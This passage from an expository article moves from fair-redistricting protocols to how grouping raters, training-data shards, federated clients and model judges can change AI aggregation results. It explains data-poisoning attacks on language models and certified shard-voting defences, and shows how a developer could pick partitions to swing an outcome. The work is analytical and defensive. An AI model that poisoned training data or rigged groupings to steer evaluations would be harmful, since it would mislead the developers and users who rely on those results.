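| 60% | 100% | 20% | 68% |

The result still favours the larger party, but a party with less than half the votes can no longer win most of the districts. In the earlier example with nine districts, a party with 25 of 81 votes could win five by drawing the map itself. When the parties take turns, the exact formula gives it two, whichever party goes first.

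Under the protocol of Pegden and his co-authors, each party freezes a district the other has drawn, so either party can stop the other from putting a whole minority group into one district. If the parties froze districts of their own, either could do this. When the group is the size of one district and there are n districts, either party can keep the share of the group in any one district to at most 2/√n, which is a third when n is 36. This guarantee holds even when districts must be connected.

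The formula for seats does not account for geography, so it fails if one party leads in every neighbourhood and therefore wins every district. It also assumes that both parties know every vote and that a majority of one is safe, but real parties want larger margins. Two parties could also cooperate to protect their sitting members, and the protocol gives smaller parties no turn.

Liang and Amenta add that going first is a considerable advantage when there are few districts. With only two, as in Montana, the protocol offers no protection. Freezing one district of the first map also fixes the other, so whoever goes first draws the whole map.

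### Other ways to divide the task

Liang and Amenta analysed a game by Dustin Mixon and Soledad Villar in which the parties take turns placing one voter at a time in a district. After each move, the player must show that a legal map is still possible. They proved that, if geography is ignored and votes are known, the smaller party can always win at least its proportional number of districts minus one.

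*Fair Division and Redistricting* (Landau and Su, 2014) describes a protocol in which a neutral person draws a series of lines across the state. For each line, each party says which side it would rather divide into districts. If the parties can agree, each draws the districts on its own side as it likes. If they cannot, the protocol randomly chooses an arrangement near the point where their preferences switch. Each party can expect roughly the average of its best and worst results among the maps that respect the chosen line. But each party still gerrymanders its part of the state, and somebody has to find a neutral person to draw the lines.

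Jamie Tucker-Foltz proposed letting one party draw the whole map and then letting the other set a minimum winning margin. A coin toss decides every district won by less than that margin, so a mapmaker who creates many narrow victories risks losing half of them. When both parties play optimally, each can expect to win within one district of its proportional share. Liang and Amenta doubt that voters would see such heavy use of chance as fair.

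## Splitting raters, training data and models in staged AI aggregation

Developers of AI systems often combine many judgments in stages. A company may have panels of human raters score a model's answers and then combine the panels' scores, or it may train many small models on separate parts of a dataset and let them vote on each prediction. Whoever assigns raters to panels or data to models has the same kind of power as an election chair who partitions the voters.

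Most of these systems have no final round in which all the voters choose again. Each group reports a score or a choice, and a fixed formula combines the reports:

| System | Voters | Groups | Second stage | Closest election model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater panels | Human raters | Panels | Mean or median of the panels' scores | Majority-of-groups, if the formula is a median |
| Group reward models | Human raters | Countries, or raters with similar tastes | Average or minimum of the groups' scores | Neither |
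| Shard voting | Training examples | Shards, each of which trains one model | The models vote | Majority-of-groups |
| Federated learning | Phones or organisations | Sets of participants | The groups' models vote, or a server combines their averages | Majority-of-groups, or a median of panel means |
| Judge panels | AI models | Model families, if the developer groups them | One vote per family | Majority-of-groups |

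The comparison is loosest for training data, since an example has no preferences and only influences what a model learns.

### Nine raters in three panels

Suppose nine people score an answer from 1 to 10. Five give it 2 and four give it 9, so the mean is 5.11. The developer puts the raters in three panels of three, takes the mean of each panel, and uses the median of the three means as the final score. There are 280 ways to form the panels:

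| Scores of 9 in each panel | Panel means | Median | Number of splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 0 | 6.67, 6.67, 2 | 6.67 | 60 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 6.67, 4.33, 4.33 | 4.33 | 180 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 9, 4.33, 2 | 4.33 | 40 |

If the pass mark is 5, the developer can decide whether the answer passes. To make the answer pass, the developer puts three of the low scorers on one panel and two high scorers and one low scorer on each of the other panels.

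If the panels report medians instead of means, this becomes the majority-of-groups rule. The same 60 splits then give a final score of 9, and all the others give 2.

Taking the mean of the three panel means removes the developer's advantage. Each rater's score is divided by three within the panel and by three again when the panel means are averaged, so it counts for one ninth of the result whichever panel the rater is in. The final score is 5.11 under all 280 splits.

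That works only because the panels are the same size. If two of the high scorers each form a panel alone and the other seven raters form the third, the panel means are 9, 9 and 4, which average 7.33. If two low scorers each form a panel alone instead, the means are 2, 2 and 6, which average 3.33. Weighting each panel by its size brings both results back to 5.11.

The developer's advantage can therefore come from a nonlinear step, such as a median, a minimum or a vote, which discards part of what the group's members reported. It can also come from unequal weights, which make a rater's influence depend on the group. A system with neither is a pooled count like those in the previous section, so the grouping cannot change its result.

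### Raters grouped by their preferences

Developers mostly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach language models what people like. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers typically combine several people's judgments of the same answers before passing them to the reward model. The paper explains that measuring agreement between raters makes sense if they are all trying to apply the same standard, but little sense if the developer wants to know what a population prefers or thinks the raters have a right to decide.

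Even a single reward model for everyone combines groups, because it learns an average of their preferences weighted by how much data each supplies. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tested this with GPT-4 imitating two groups of users with different tastes. They varied the size of the groups and measured how often the reward model predicted each group's choices:

| Ratio of the groups | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
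|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Once one group was twice as large as the other, the model predicted the smaller group's choices less accurately than a coin toss would.

Their alternative is to train a separate reward model for each group. An algorithm assigns each rater to the model that best explains that rater's choices, retrains each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats. In a test with 60 simulated users from two groups, the algorithm sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. The language model is then trained to increase the reward of whichever group is currently worst off, an approach called max-min.

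Chakraborty and colleagues trained the max-min version on an even mix of the two groups. On one dataset, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the untrained base model's 57.5% of the time when judging by the first group's tastes and 60% when judging by the second's. A model trained with a single reward model on the same mix scored 56% and 52%. Another, trained with a single reward model on a 10:1 mix, scored 55.1% and 45.1%, but that comparison is less fair because the mixes differ. The test used only 50 prompts.

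The simulation had two real groups to find, but actual raters can differ by age, country, politics and much else, so the developer has to decide how many groups there are. Under max-min, that decision can change the result by giving a dissenter a veto or taking it away, even if every score stays the same. Suppose nine raters score answer A at 8 and answer B at 5, while a tenth scores A at 1 and B at 5. If the tenth rater is a separate group, A's worst group score is 1 and B wins. If the tenth rater shares a group with three of the others, that group gives A an average of 6.25, and A wins.

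Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that max-min with separate reward models performs poorly when the worst-off group is a minority. Their method learns the traits that the groups' judgments share and improved the win rate by up to 20%.

### Countries as groups

Some developers want to use people's preferences without collecting them in one place. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, treated each country in the Pew Research Center's global surveys as a group. A central server sends a model's answers to every group, a small local model scores them by that country's opinions, and the server combines the scores into one reward. The standard ways to combine N group scores r₁, …, r_N are all cases of one formula:

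(1/α) log((1/N) Σ exp(α rᵢ)).

As α approaches zero this becomes the average, for very large α it approaches the highest score, and for very negative α the lowest.

Srewa and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. If two groups have past scores of 0.6 and 0.8, their weights are 88% and 12%. On an index where 1 means every group is equally satisfied, this version reached about 0.99 under two of the satisfaction measures. A model without preference training scored between 0.83 and 0.98.

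*APPA* (2026) reports a similar compromise in tests on three families of models. Averaging neglected the worst-served groups, and using the minimum reduced overall satisfaction. Adjusting the weights improved the result for the worst-served group by up to 28% compared with averaging, and in most tests it kept overall satisfaction higher than using the minimum did.

These comparisons keep the groups fixed and vary the formula, but the grouping can also change the result, even with a plain average. If two countries give an answer 0.8 and a third gives it 0.2, the average is 0.6. If the developer merges the first two into one region, the average falls to 0.5. Giving every country equal weight also gives a citizen of a small country more influence than a citizen of a large one. Because the raw preferences never leave the groups, an outsider cannot easily check what another grouping would have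 produced.

A developer can also choose whose preferences to use. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a system that builds a personal reward model for each rater and treats these models as potential jurors. Choosing the jury is closer to control by adding or deleting voters than to control by partition.

### Training data in shards

An attacker can poison a model by adding harmful examples to its training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a defence that divides the data into k separate shards, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. Since each example belongs to only one shard, adding or removing an example can change only one vote.

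This gives a guarantee, called a certificate, for each prediction. Suppose 32 of 50 models label a picture "cat" and 12 label it "dog", with ties going to "cat". Adding or removing one training example can, at worst, turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which cuts the lead of 20 by two. The label therefore survives any ten such changes, whatever the attacker puts in the examples. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. If ties went to "dog", the label would be guaranteed to survive only nine changes.

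A certificate can never exceed k/2, so more shards allow larger certificates, but they also leave each model with less data. Levine and Feizi measured both effects on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs:

| Dataset | Shards | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that at least half of the test images survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
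| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | Under half are correct even without an attack |

Levine and Feizi assign an image to a shard by adding up its pixel values, dividing by k and taking the remainder. A fixed rule like this for turning data into a number is called a hash function. An image's shard depends only on that image, so the attacker cannot move other people's examples. The attacker can adjust the pixels of a poisoned image to place it in a particular shard, but the certificate already covers the worst case, in which every change hits a different shard.

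The certificate gives much less protection against whoever chooses the hash function. Moving one example from one shard to another changes two models, so it can reduce the lead by four votes. A prediction that survives 448 additions or removals therefore survives 224 moves. But replacing the hash function that assigns 60,000 images to 1,200 shards would move all but about 50 of the images.

Recent work questions whether so many shards are necessary. The original certificate assumes that a single bad example can flip a shard's model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many false labels it takes to flip each model, using a mathematical idealisation of very wide neural networks. On CIFAR-10, the median prediction survived 219 false labels with ten shards and 173 with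 1,000. With ten shards, the older method could never certify a prediction against more than five. In further tests, a single model trained on all the data had much better guarantees than an ensemble of the same kind of model trained on separate shards.

Finding the cheapest attack means choosing which models to flip and to which labels. Trying every combination takes exponential time, but a polynomial-time method exists because the attacker only has to get one rival past the current winner, as when blocking a candidate under approval voting. The attack still succeeds if a third label ends up ahead of both.

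### A run-off between models

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round to shard voting. The two labels with the most votes advance, and each model's vote then goes to whichever of the two it scored higher. This resembles the final round in voter partition, except that all the models vote together in the first round too.

Suppose three of seven models choose "cat", two choose "dog" and two choose "bird", and the last four all rank "cat" second. In a single round, changing one vote from "cat" to "dog" makes "dog" win. With a run-off between the top two, "cat" wins five to two, and after any one change it still wins by at least four to three, provided ties for a place in the run-off go to "cat".

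The second round gives an attacker new options. The attacker can push the current winner out of the final by getting two other labels ahead of it, or replace the runner-up with a third label that does better in the final, much as a chair under plurality picks a convenient opponent. Rezaei and colleagues accounted for all of these options, and the certificates still improved.

The advantage is larger for language models. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divided a set of human preferences into 20 shards and trained a model on each. They then measured how often the first token of a response, a word or part of a word, was certain to stay the same after poisoning:

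| Model | 5 poisoned examples, one round | 5 poisoned examples, run-off | 9 poisoned examples, one round | 9 poisoned examples, run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 70% | 96% | 46% | 62% |
| Gemma2-2B | 45% | 91% | 10% | 42% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 67% | 95% | 23% | 54% |

In another test, they trained 500 models on separate sets of 100 examples to choose the right software tool for a request. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the system call a different tool. That is almost the maximum possible with 500 models, so nearly all of them must have agreed. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for a model without the training, but running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

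### Federated learning

In federated learning, clients such as phones or hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting model changes to a server, which usually averages them. A malicious client can send arbitrary changes.

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adapted shard voting to this setting. The server assigns each client to a group by hashing the client's user ID, each group trains its own model, and the models vote. Clients cannot change their IDs after registration, so they cannot choose their groups. With 1,000 clients and 500 groups, the vote was guaranteed to label at least 81% of MNIST digits correctly even if 100 clients were malicious.

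The guarantee can depend heavily on how the hash groups the clients. In *CARVY-FL*, Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) studied clients with very different data, where some might have only pictures of the digits 0 and 1 and others only 2 and 3. A model trained on a group with only the first kind of client gets no examples of a 2 and may mistake it for a 1. Random assignment produces some lopsided groups, so the certified accuracy varies widely from one assignment to the next.

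Their remedy is to have the server spread clients with similar data across the groups. Each client first trains briefly and reports the changes to its model, which the server uses to estimate what kind of data the client has. This system tolerated nearly twice as many malicious clients as one with random groups.

Other systems instead group similar clients together. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, describes hierarchical systems that combine updates within each such cluster, which improves performance and saves resources. Nakada and colleagues warn that if these clusters then vote, each may do well on its own kind of data and badly on the other clusters' data.

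Many federated systems combine numbers instead of votes, and the nine-rater problem also arises in them. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) proposes averaging clients' updates in small random groups (buckets) before applying a rule that resists extreme values, such as the median. Averaging makes the honest updates more alike, but one malicious client can corrupt a whole bucket's average.

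Suppose seven honest clients send the value 2 and two malicious ones send 100. The median of all nine is 2. With three buckets of three, the result depends on where the malicious clients land:

| Malicious clients | Bucket means | Median |
|---|---|---|
| In the same bucket | 67.33, 2, 2 | 2 |
| In different buckets | 34.67, 34.67, 2 | 34.67 |

The malicious clients land in different buckets in three draws out of four. Bucketing is therefore safe only if malicious clients are rare enough for the bucket size. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) makes the general argument that, in the worst case, buckets of size s multiply the malicious share by s, and that no bucket size guarantees that the honest updates become more alike in every draw. The server draws new buckets in each training round, so the attacker can wait for a favourable one. The paper's own method, which mixes each update with the ones most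 similar to it, avoids the random draw and had consistently smaller errors. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing such defences, lets researchers apply this kind of mixing and then a robust rule.

### Panels of model judges

Developers increasingly have AI models grade other models' answers, often by majority vote among several judges. A panel is much more reliable than one judge if the judges make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones.

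Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, n judges with an average correlation ρ carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so these ten are equivalent to 10/2.89, or about 3.5, independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a lower figure of about 2.2 for a panel of nine, and finds that no way of weighting the votes can make up for the missing independence.

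These results give developers a good reason to group judges, but grouping also lets developers influence the verdict. Suppose five judges from one company vote for answer A, while two judges from each of two other companies vote for B. A simple majority chooses A by five to four. If each company's judges share one vote, B wins by two to one. The second result may be better if the five judges mostly make the same mistakes. But a developer who chooses between the two methods after seeing the votes can pick the winner.

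Company names are also an unreliable guide to which judges give similar judgments, since Hossain and colleagues found even stronger correlations among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. They recommend using trusted examples to choose the voting method before applying it to new ones. The same precaution would work for choosing the groups.

### Choosing the groups on purpose

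Nobody appears to have published a study of deliberate partitioning as an attack on any of these AI systems. Research on poisoning assumes that the attacker controls some examples or clients, and Nakada and colleagues state that their server is honest. The closest evidence is comparisons like theirs, which show that grouping alone can change how well a system works. A dishonest server could use the same information about clients' data to build lopsided groups.

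The usual assumptions about the chair's knowledge and power are more realistic here than in most settings. A developer who groups raters after collecting their scores knows every ballot and can try one split after another in private. In the nine-rater example, there is a 91% chance that the answer passes under at least one of ten random splits, and a computer can check all 280 possible splits almost instantly.

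Few of the hardness results in earlier sections offer protection here. Raters often compare just two answers, and with two options the run-off model gives a chair no power over a majority. Under the majority-of-groups rule, a developer who can put any rater in any panel only has to count the raters who favor each answer to work out how to split them. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens, so there are plenty of candidates, but the plurality proof with ties-promote depends on voters changing their support when a candidate misses the final, and shard voting usually has no final.

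Some hardness remains in theory. If the raters' scores can take many different values and the developer wants the median of many panel means to reach a target, the developer must form enough panels of three whose scores add up to at least a fixed number B. This problem includes 3-Partition, the NP-complete problem of dividing numbers into threes with equal sums. If there are also enough raters who score zero to fill one panel fewer than the number of threes required, the median reaches the target only if the other scores form threes that each add up to exactly B.

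On a ten-point scale, however, there are only 220 different kinds of panel, and an integer program needs one variable for each kind, regardless of the number of raters. A developer would also rarely need an exact fit.

With shards and federated groups, the developer can't work out how a model will vote by counting its training examples, and has to train the models to find out. Neither the fast algorithms nor the hardness proofs therefore apply. Ghitu and Wicker trained and deployed their 500 small models in under two hours on one graphics processor, so trying 100 partitions would take about eight days, or two hours with 100 processors. For large models, this could be impractical. A better optimiser could reduce the number of partitions tried, but testing each one would still require training models.

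A developer can choose a partition by its result without any dishonest intent. For example, a developer who tests 100 hash functions and keeps the one with the best benchmark score has selected the groups this way, and may not notice which other predictions have changed.

A hash function limits the developer's choice of groups only if the function, the number of groups and the rule for combining them are public and fixed in advance. The same is true of other neutral-looking ways of forming groups. Otherwise the developer can get a new partition by adding a different number to every user ID before hashing. Where the data can't be public, an auditor could at least rerun the final stages with several other random groupings and report how often the result changes.
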